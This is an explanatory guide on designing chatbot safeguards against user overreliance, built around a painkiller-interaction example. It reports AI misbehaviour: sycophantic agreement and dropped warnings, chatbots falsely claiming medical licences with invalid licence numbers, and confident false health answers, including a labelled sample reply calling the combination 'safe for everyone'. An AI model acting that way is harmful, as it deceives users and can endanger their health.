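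People may check only when they think it is worth the effort, which would help explain these mixed results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone, but not in easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to check or when a right answer earned more money.

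In a simplified version of this account, a user checks an answer when

e × s × h > c

where *e* is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *s* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *h* is the value of avoiding the mistake and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the user with the sore back thinks there is a 1% chance that the painkiller answer is wrong and an 80% chance that the leaflet would reveal the error. They would spend two hours to avoid the mistake, so the check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 120 minutes, or about one minute. Reading the leaflet takes three minutes, so they skip it. If the real chance of an error is 5%, the check is worth almost five minutes and they should have read it.

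The designer can influence whether the user checks the answer in several ways. A targeted warning makes the user think an error is more likely, and mentioning kidney damage gives them more reason to avoid one. Quoting the right lines from the label might cut the time needed to half a minute, which would make the check worthwhile even for someone who sees only a 1% chance of an error.

Users who think a check is a waste of time will still think so when it is required. They will look for the quickest way past it, which is usually to click without reading.

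Asking users to check an answer is most useful when they would probably skip a worthwhile check and the designer can offer a quick, reliable one.

Buçinca and colleagues instead think people over-rely on AI because they form a general impression of how good it is and then follow it, without weighing each answer. If they are right, making checks easier won't be enough, because users won't consider checking unless a prompt interrupts them. The maze studies show that easier checks can work without an interruption, but people in a maze have a puzzle to solve, while a chatbot user may already feel finished. A designer can find out which explanation fits the product by comparing a quoted passage alone with the same passage and a prompt.

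### How prompts fail

Users may learn to click through prompts by habit. If 5% of the answers with a prompt are wrong, a user who checks perfectly still has a 60% chance of finding no errors in the first ten checks. If 30% are wrong, that chance falls to about 3%. Prompts that often lead to an error give people a reason to keep reading them. This argument rests on arithmetic because the experiments described here were too short to measure how quickly people stop paying attention, and *VArify* leaves habituation to future research.

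People can also put their effort into satisfying the software. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks and tested six ways of slowing down their use of a chatbot. One design required at least 20 words in every request, and the researchers had to stop people from padding requests with repeated words. Another asked people to draft their own response before seeing the chatbot's. All six made the tasks take longer and feel harder, and people sometimes worked on meeting the requirement instead of their writing. The researchers had already dropped long waits from the study because waiting seemed likely to feel like a punishment.

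If checking takes too much effort, users may stop using the chatbot. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of long-term users, 22 participants had stopped using AI for particular tasks but still used it for others. Stopping may be good if someone with a question about ibuprofen asks a pharmacist instead, but bad if they switch to a chatbot with no safeguards.

Prompts can also lead people to reject correct answers, as they probably did in the meal experiment. Asking only "Are you sure you want to trust this?" is especially risky, because it leaves users to guess whether the answer is right.

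Finally, the check itself may be unreliable. If the button only queries the same model again, the model may repeat its error, which would then appear with a tick beside it. A model's summary of a good source is also risky. *VArify* warns that readers who trust such a summary may look less closely at the evidence, so they could miss anything the model left out.

### When to show a prompt

Buçinca and colleagues recommend keeping the most effective forcing designs for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision a great deal. The designer can put this into practice by combining the possible harm with the doubt about the answer:

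| Possible harm | Doubt about the answer | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | No prompt |
| Serious | Low | The supporting passage and an optional check button |
| Serious | High | The passage and a required question before the chatbot's advice |
| Serious, but the user can't judge the evidence | High | A referral to someone who can |
| Possible emergency | Any | Advice to get help immediately, with nothing to click first |

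Doubt is high if at least one of these is true: the chatbot gives conflicting answers when asked the same question again, the log contains many errors on this kind of question, no source supports the answer, or the answer depends on facts the user hasn't given. Doubt is high for the painkiller question because the user hasn't given their age or said how well their kidneys work.

The designer should also limit how often users see a required question. A reasonable starting limit is one answer in 20. Experts should regularly check a sample of the answers that triggered a question. If fewer than about one in five are wrong, the designer should narrow the rule so that it triggers fewer questions, unless the possible harm is severe enough to justify more false alarms. Both numbers are guesses, and the designer should replace them with test results. A user who has already read the label's warning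 shouldn't have to answer the same question again later in the conversation.

### Feedback and practice questions

Pay and immediate feedback helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, so chatbot users may check more carefully if they learn what their checks achieved. A chatbot can't give feedback on every answer, because its designer usually doesn't know which ones are wrong. But after a user checks a source, the chatbot can tell them what the check established, for example "The label contradicts 'safe for everyone', so the answer now says to ask a pharmacist first."

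Practice questions let the chatbot tell users whether they were right, because the designer knows the answer in advance. When people first use the chatbot for health questions, it could offer them a short answer containing one false claim, ask them to find the false claim using a leaflet, and then show them the error. It must clearly label this as an exercise, since a user could act on a planted error about medicines.

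The exercise should teach people how to check an answer as well as where chatbots go wrong, because a user who knows an answer is doubtful still may not know the right one. One exercise at the start and another when a new model has different weaknesses would take a few minutes a year. The designer can test the exercises by comparing how many later errors users catch with and without them.

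## Set the chatbot's tone and conversational habits

A verification prompt appears with only a few answers, but every answer has a tone. Five conversational habits can discourage users from judging what they read, and the painkiller answer could contain all of them:

- **Warmth:** "Great question! I'm sorry your back hurts."
- **Certainty:** "There's no need to worry."
- **Agreement:** The user replies that a friend takes both drugs, and the chatbot drops a warning it has just given.
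- **Claims to credentials:** "Speaking as a medical expert…"
- **Reluctance to say "I don't know":** The chatbot has no information about the user's kidneys but answers as if it did.

Deleting the words "as a medical expert" removes only the most obvious claim to authority. Ibrahim and colleagues describe "expert mimicry", in which citations, a neat structure and assertive phrasing make an answer sound like an expert's. Agreement with the user can also be subtle. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* gives the example of a chatbot that praises self-driving cars, then abandons its arguments when the user expresses distrust.

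A designer can change these habits through the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Labels on a flattering chatbot hardly changed its influence, so removing the flattery is more likely to work than warning users about it.

### Why training favours confident, agreeable answers

Companies usually train chatbots on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Because raters like answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to favour such answers. A rater who knows nothing about lisinopril also can't tell that "safe for everyone" is false, and may find it more helpful than a question about their age.

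Even a mild preference can become a strong habit. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the confident answer to the cautious one. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the gap between their rewards is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, and

odds of the confident answer after training = odds before × e^(gap ÷ β)

where β measures how strongly training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If the two answers were equally common before and β is 0.1, the chatbot ends up giving the confident one about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this formula.

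*Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that training for helpfulness also makes answers seem to come from a person. "I'm sorry", for instance, implies feelings the model lacks. According to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, users often complain when a service marketed as an oracle refuses to answer, and such complaints led Altman to promise "much less lazy" models in 2024. But a company can reduce refusals without encouraging guesses, because refusing a task is different from admitting ignorance.

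One remedy is to change the scoring. If a right answer gains one point, "I don't know" gains nothing and a wrong answer loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues recommend penalties of this kind. These penalties don't correct the raters' preferences, so a company could also have pharmacists rate the answers about medicines. Another remedy is to write down how the model should behave and train it to comply, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

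### A warm chatbot and a polite one

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested the effect of a warm chatbot tone on people who were free to search the web. Their 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, with links. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and a cheerful offer to continue at the end. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

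When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but warmth raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer almost as much (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. It also didn't significantly reduce the share of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong.

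Warmth did not predict whether people checked an answer. Checking depended mostly on the person, as 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other sites, but the researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected their trust. People were also more likely to look elsewhere if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. A neutral tone would probably not get the 63 to check, so they would still need other safeguards.

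Checking ordinary websites didn't predict better results either. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but this is a correlation, and a second chatbot may repeat the first one's error. The sample may also be unusual, because many people dropped out rather than install the extension.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave 120 students a simulated chatbot to help with a 30-question quiz, and the chatbot got nine questions wrong. For 52 of these students, its answers contained formal politeness markers, as in "With respect, Julia Morgan […] designed Hearst Castle". Another 76 students took the quiz without a chatbot.

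Students with the neutral chatbot chose its false answer on 25% of questions, and those with the polite one did so on 20%. These must be shares of all 30 questions, because the reported quiz scores would otherwise be impossible. So students accepted about seven and a half of the neutral chatbot's nine false answers (83%) and about six of the polite one's (67%). They accepted about 90% of the right answers from both. Overall quiz scores were almost the same, at 68% and 69%.

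The two studies' results may differ because the researchers changed the chatbot's tone in different ways. Yazan and colleagues added enthusiasm and friendliness, while Pak and colleagues added stiff, formal phrases that may have slowed readers down. Students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, which fits this explanation. They also had reason to look for errors because they learned after every question whether they had been right, feedback that Yazan's participants did not get.

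Some of the polite wording may also have suggested doubt. One false answer ended with the statement that the matter "warrants polite further inquiry". The review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* describes Pak's chatbot as using "polite or hedged language". However, the researchers meant to add politeness rather than uncertainty, and the quiz was not about healthcare.

Nobody has compared the two manners in one experiment, so this way of reconciling the findings is a guess. It gives a designer a reason to cut compliments and emojis from factual answers, but no reason to add "With respect". Pak and colleagues acknowledge that the politeness may have worked because it was new to the students, in which case the benefit would fade.

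### Questions that make the answer feel settled

A chatbot can ask for important details that users often leave out. But *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that such questions have a side effect. The 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, then followed their replies.

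Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, under one answer the lock would be installed in two weeks, but the person needed it within one.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

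Acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so people became more accepting but not clearly worse at telling the two apart. Some of this was reasonable because the answers suited their preferences better. But people also felt less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant did not change significantly.

After the assistant asked questions, people accepted 60% of answers with an error on a topic it had asked about, compared with 43% of answers with an error elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic feels settled once the assistant has asked about it, or that people look less closely at advice that follows their own choice. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

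A chatbot that asks about kidney disease could therefore make a wrong answer about kidneys more convincing. The painkiller error may also be harder to spot than the errors in the main experiment. In a 21-person pilot, six people noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a false fact.

Zheng and colleagues recommend telling users what the questions have established and what remains open. They also suggest that the software more carefully check any parts of the answer that rely on users' replies. For the painkiller question, it could compare those parts with the official label again.

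### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under this version, models should be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

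According to a passage on respecting users' reasoning, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their decision. An August update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". For example, if a user asks how much ibuprofen to take "since it's safe with lisinopril", a good answer would correct the premise before discussing a dose.

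Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model, Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express no more confidence than it has and to support people's independent thinking. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. On the painkiller question, a chatbot following either document should behave in much the same way. Specific rules are easier to test, but a description of character may be more useful in cases nobody foresaw.

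Neither document guarantees that a model will behave as described. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published in March, reports OpenAI's own measurements. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of test prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The test used 596 prompts to cover 225 parts of the Model Spec, on average fewer than three per part, and an OpenAI model graded the answers. The overall figures don't show how often the models state uncertainty when they should, and they predate the October revision. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

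A designer should therefore test these habits in the finished product. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* outlines an earlier Model Spec in which "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the weakest kind of default. An instruction to sound friendly and decisive could easily override such a default.

### Two versions of the painkiller answer

This version closes the matter:

This sample reply shows a tone to avoid, and its claim that the combination is safe for everyone is false:

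> Great question! Yes, you can take ibuprofen with lisinopril. The combination is safe for everyone, so there's no need to worry. Feel better soon!

This one leaves the user with something to judge:

> Ibuprofen may not be safe for you. It can harm the kidneys of some people who take lisinopril, and it can weaken lisinopril's effect on blood pressure. Paracetamol is generally safer. How old are you? Do you have kidney disease? How much ibuprofen do you plan to take, and for how many days? Your answers can reveal a risk, but they can't prove ibuprofen is safe for you. A pharmacist can also check your other medicines, such as water tablets, and tell you whether you need a kidney test.

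The risk comes before the questions because some users will leave without replying. The last paragraph explains what a pharmacist would add, which gives the user a better reason to ask one than a bare "consult a professional" does.

Suppose the user replies that they are 44, have no kidney disease and want to take ibuprofen for a week. To avoid making the matter feel settled, the next answer could be:

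> Your age and having no known kidney disease lower the risk, but I don't know what other medicines you take or how well your kidneys work now. It's best to check with a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, or to use paracetamol if it's suitable for you.

If the user then writes "My friend takes both and is fine", the chatbot should explain that this doesn't show the combination is safe for the user. It should change its advice only in response to relevant facts or evidence, and say what led to the change.

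### Users who find this annoying or patronising

A pharmacist who asks about the same two drugs wants the details of the interaction, not questions about her own kidney function. Repeated questions may make other users feel that the chatbot doubts their ability to decide. The Model Spec warns that a model risks "paternalism or worse" when it substitutes its own judgement for the user's.

Sounding unsure about everything could also lead users to reject correct answers. In Yazan's experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

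The designer can avoid much of this by having the chatbot ask a question only if different replies would lead to different advice. It would ask about age and kidney disease, but not the brand of ibuprofen. If a user asks what lisinopril does, the chatbot should answer without asking anything first.

Asking users a few relevant questions may annoy them less than designers fear. Zheng's participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and only 17% felt that answering them took extra effort. However, participants were making everyday decisions and answered two multiple-choice questions for each, so the result may not apply to professionals who ask a chatbot dozens of questions a day.

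Professionals could have a setting for brief, technical answers. It should remove the explanations and personal questions but keep the conditions that make an answer true. A pharmacist, for example, would see "Risk of acute kidney failure, especially in patients who are elderly or volume-depleted or who have poor kidney function." The chatbot can't verify that the user is a pharmacist, so the setting should never present something that is safe for some people as safe for everyone.

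The charge of paternalism is strongest when a chatbot withholds information or keeps arguing after the user has decided. The second version of the painkiller answer avoids both by giving the risk and the alternative immediately and leaving the user free to ignore the questions and decide what to take.

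## Check the claims and warnings against the law

Having a chatbot begin an answer with "Speaking as a medical expert" may be illegal, and may also discourage users from checking the answer. Before launch, the designer should show a lawyer the list of claims and warnings and ask what the company may claim about the chatbot's expertise, and how far a warning protects the company or the user. The answers vary by jurisdiction, and those given here describe the law in early December 2026.

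### Claims to do a professional's job

DoNotPay advertised its online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against the company. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" drafted documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to test the quality and accuracy of its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

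The FTC approved its final order against DoNotPay 5–0 on January 16, 2025. The order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. In its summary of the proposed order, the FTC described a wider ban that covered unsupported claims to substitute for any professional service.

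The order binds only DoNotPay, but the complaint shows other companies what evidence the FTC expected to find. A company that wants to promise "pharmacist-level answers about medicines" should first give the same questions to its chatbot and to pharmacists. Other pharmacists should then mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

No test could support the claim "PhD-level expert in anything", because it covers every subject. A company might defend it as obvious boasting, which US advertising law allows when nobody would take it literally. That defence is less convincing if the company also publishes test results to show that its model matches experts.

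### Claims to hold a licence

Evidence of quality doesn't help a company whose chatbot falsely claims to hold a licence. California law already barred unlicensed people from using titles and phrases that imply a health care licence. California's *Assembly Bill No. 489*, which the governor approved on October 11, 2025, makes those bans enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice.

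The law covers a system's "advertising or functionality", so it applies to the chatbot's answers as well as the company's advertisements. The boards that license health professionals enforce it and can seek a court order. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, so one phrase in the chatbot's standing instructions could lead to thousands of violations in a day.

"PhD-level expert" probably falls outside this law, because a doctorate is not a health care licence. "I'm your pharmacist" is much riskier, and "Speaking as a medical expert" is in between. A company that wants to sell an "AI nurse", like the one in Landrum's experiment, should get legal advice on the name even if every advertisement makes clear that the nurse is software.

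On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania used an older law to sue Character Technologies over a chatbot that claimed to be a doctor. The company's service, Character.AI, lets users create characters and talk to them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, a "Doctor of psychiatry".

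The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess him for medication, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". The character then claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By April 17, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

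The state argues that the company is practising medicine without a licence. The governor's office, the Shapiro Administration, said it was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. The court does not appear to have ruled on the allegations yet.

Under the state's Medical Practice Act, the court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was harmed. A warning that characters are fictional may therefore help the company less than it would in a case about whether a user was misled. The company might also argue that users wrote the characters. That defence would not help a different company that had itself instructed its chatbot to pose as a doctor.

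Like Emilie, characters on five other sites gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers to reporters from the news organisation Spotlight PA, who were trying popular companion and role-playing chatbots (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*). The reporters sometimes had to write the doctor's description themselves. A designer can run the same test by asking the chatbot whether it is a licensed pharmacist and what its licence number is, then repeating both questions after telling it to play a licensed pharmacist.

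### Two cases about wrong answers

After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page stating that the airline gave no bereavement reductions after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay.

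In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims ruling dated February 14, 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to "double-check" one part of its website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

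Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot linked to the correct page, so a company shouldn't expect a link to the NHS to excuse the claim "safe for everyone". But the ruling doesn't show that warnings are useless in court, because it mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong. Air Canada did rely on its contract terms, but the tribunal found that defence unproven because the airline never provided a copy of them.

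Warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided on May 19, 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman quotes the court's reasons. Riehl had seen repeated warnings about false output and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the claim as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

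One of the warnings was about Riehl's specific request, which makes it closer to a targeted warning than to the line under the text box. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open his link and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed, according to a passage from the ruling quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank.

OpenAI also had defences that did not depend on Riehl's disbelief. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would make false statements, but the court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company was. As a public figure in this matter, Walters had to show "actual malice", meaning OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. He did not rebut an expert's evidence that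 OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors. He also admitted he had suffered no loss.

### Why the results differ

The painkiller question resembles each case in some ways:

| | Moffatt | Walters | The painkiller question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complains | The user | The person the answer was about | The user |
| Did the user believe the answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What could have alerted the user? | A link to the correct rule | General warnings and one about the request | A general warning |
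| Whose subject was it? | The company's own fares | Someone else's lawsuit | Medicines made by others |
| What was the loss? | Money | None | Possible kidney damage |

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required a careless, misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Walters claimed defamation, which depended on whether a reader could reasonably take ChatGPT's statement as fact. In both cases, it mattered whether the user had reason to believe the chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to think the airline was wrong about its own fares, but Riehl had several reasons to doubt ChatGPT.

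A user harmed by the painkiller answer could point to reliance and injury, as Moffatt did, and the company could respond by pointing to its warning, as OpenAI did. The user might then cite the company's advertising, because a company that has promised an expert will find it harder to call reliance unreasonable. Neither ruling settles that argument. Goldman thinks *Walters* was too weak a case to offer more than limited guidance, though he notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, such lawsuits have no future.

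A newer lawsuit is closer to the painkiller question. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued in California. He alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Unlike Riehl, he says he relied on the answers.

A warning can help a company in court without helping the user. It may even weaken the user's case by making it look unreasonable to have relied on the chatbot. General warnings barely change what people do, so designers should judge a warning by whether users act on it and let lawyers assess its value as a defence.

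### What the Italian regulator accepted as a warning

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has examined the wording and position of warnings in a case it opened against the Chinese company DeepSeek on April 2, 2025. *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, quotes the allegations.

The only notice in DeepSeek's chat window read "AI-generated, for reference only". The competition authority considered this too generic to tell an average consumer that answers might be false. The notice also appeared only in English, even when the conversation was in Italian. The home, registration and login pages had no warning. DeepSeek's terms of use mentioned errors and told users not to treat answers as professional advice. However, the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page to find the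 link.

The authority saw the missing warning as more serious because people could use DeepSeek for almost anything, including health, finance and law. Without a clear warning, they might choose the product and later act on its answers, wrongly believing it was fully reliable.

The authority closed the case on December 16, 2025, without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law, after the company made binding commitments. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, summarises them. DeepSeek had 90 days to:

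- put a permanent banner in Italian below the text box, telling users to always verify the answers because they may contain inaccuracies, with a link to the terms
- add a banner to the registration page
- show an extra banner inside the conversation when a question concerns sensitive subjects such as law, medicine or finance
- translate its terms into Italian
- work on reducing false answers through better training and access to reputable sources.

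On April 30, 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced the outcome together with those of similar cases against the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. Those cases also ended with commitments and no finding of infringement. NOVA AI agreed to explain that it only gives access to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. Without that explanation, a customer might have assumed that it did, and that this provided an extra check.

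The commitments bind only these companies, but the authority is still pursuing the issue. On November 16, 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported a new case against Use AI, a subscription service that offers several companies' models. The case is partly about how the service discloses the risk of false answers, and the authority has 270 days to complete it.

The line under ChatGPT's text box is similar to DeepSeek's new permanent banner. DeepSeek's extra banner would appear beside the painkiller answer because the question is medical. But it would also appear beside a correct explanation of what lisinopril does, and a general reminder to verify wouldn't direct anyone to the leaflet. The Italian measures are a reasonable minimum for disclosure, and the designer can add the targeted warning about combining medicines.

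### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require companies to keep users thinking for themselves or to warn them that an answer may be wrong. A chatbot could meet the requirement by displaying "You are talking to an AI" and still tell the user that ibuprofen is safe for everyone.

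This duty has applied since August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The EU published guidelines on the transparency rules in July, and CorCom's *AI Act, le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026) lists chatbots among the subjects they cover.

Article 14 is much closer to the safeguards a designer needs. It requires companies to build systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. It also names automation bias as a tendency those people must be able to stay aware of.

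But Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess students. It also concerns people assigned to oversee a system, like the hospital pharmacist who reviews alerts, rather than a consumer with a sore back. A general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about ibuprofen would not normally count as high-risk. A product intended for diagnosis or treatment might, because it can fall under the rules for medical devices. The lawyer should therefore check how the company describes the product's purpose.

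The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The delay didn't change the oversight duties for Annex III systems. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

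A designer can still use Article 14 as a voluntary checklist. For the painkiller answer, that would mean showing what information about the user the chatbot lacks, making the source easy to read and leaving the user free to reject the advice.

### What to keep on file

The designer should keep dated copies of:

- every public claim, with the evidence the company had when it made the claim and the model and settings it tested
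- the results of asking the chatbot whether it holds a professional licence, including when a user tells it to play a doctor
- screenshots of every warning, on each screen and in each language
- every version of the terms of use, so that the company can produce the one that applied on a given day
- known errors, when the company learned of them and what it did about them
- tests of whether users noticed the warnings and acted on them
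- the lawyer's view of whether the product is high-risk under the AI Act, with the date of the next review.

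## Test whether the safeguards work

A designer can test a safeguard by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of users and comparing how the two halves treat right and wrong answers. In a trial before launch, the designer can plant errors and so knows which answers are wrong. After launch, the designer has to find the errors in real conversations, but can follow users for months.

### Run a trial before launch

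Suppose the designer wants to test the targeted warning about combining medicines. The trial could go like this:

1. Choose six questions about combining medicines from real conversations, including the painkiller question, and keep the users' wording.
2. Write a right and a wrong answer to each, matched in length and tone, and have a pharmacist check both. Where possible, use errors the chatbot has really made.
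3. Randomly assign people to see the answers with or without the warning. Give each person five right answers and one wrong one, and pick the question with the wrong answer at random.
4. Before showing each answer, ask for the person's own, with "I don't know" as an option, and for their confidence from 0 to 100.
5. Show the chatbot's answer and let people check it however they like, including on another website or by phone.
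6. Ask for a final answer and a new confidence rating.
7. After the last question, ask what people checked and what they found.
8. Tell everyone which answer was false and what the right one is.

The questions about checking come late because asking them earlier would prompt people to check. A check counts as successful only if the person can say what was wrong with the answer.

One person's record might show that they first chose "I don't know", read that ibuprofen is "safe for everyone", opened the leaflet but missed the line about painkillers, and finished 85% sure that the combination was safe. The warning worked, because the person tried to check, but they needed the right passage from the leaflet. If a trial recorded only the final answer, the warning would look like a failure. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all studies measure reliance, but few directly measure whether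 people doubted or checked the answer.

Asking people for their own answers first is a cognitive forcing function, so it may make everyone in the trial more careful than they would be at home. It is also standard practice, used in 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). The designer can add two groups who skip that step, one with the warning and one without. If the warning helps only people who answered first, it probably won't work well in the real product.

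### Calculate two reliance ratios

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this share also counts cases where people would have made the same mistake alone. The acceptance rates in the puzzle experiments counted these cases too.

They therefore leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

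relative AI reliance = people who switched to the right answer ÷ people who were wrong at first when the AI was right

relative self-reliance = people who kept the right answer ⁠÷ people who were right at first when the AI was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. They measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, and how often people kept their own answer when only they were right. Both rates would be 100% if people always knew whom to believe. Without explanations from the AI, the rates were 30% and 72%. People's main problem was relying on the AI too little, which a count of accepted errors would have missed.

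The table shows an invented trial with 200 answers in each group. The chatbot is wrong half the time to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Person's first answer | Chatbot's answer | Cases in each group | Right at the end, no safeguard | Right at the end, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
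| **Total** | | **200** | **98** | **90** |

With the safeguard, relative self-reliance doubles from 25% (10 of 40) to 50% (20 of 40), but relative AI reliance falls from 80% (48 of 60) to 50% (30 of 60), so people end up with eight fewer right answers. A company could still truthfully announce that its chatbot now talks a third fewer people out of a right answer.

The loss would be much larger with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. If people behaved as they did in the trial, the safeguard would save 5 right answers and lose 171 for every 1,000 answers. Users' accuracy would drop from 84% to about 68%.

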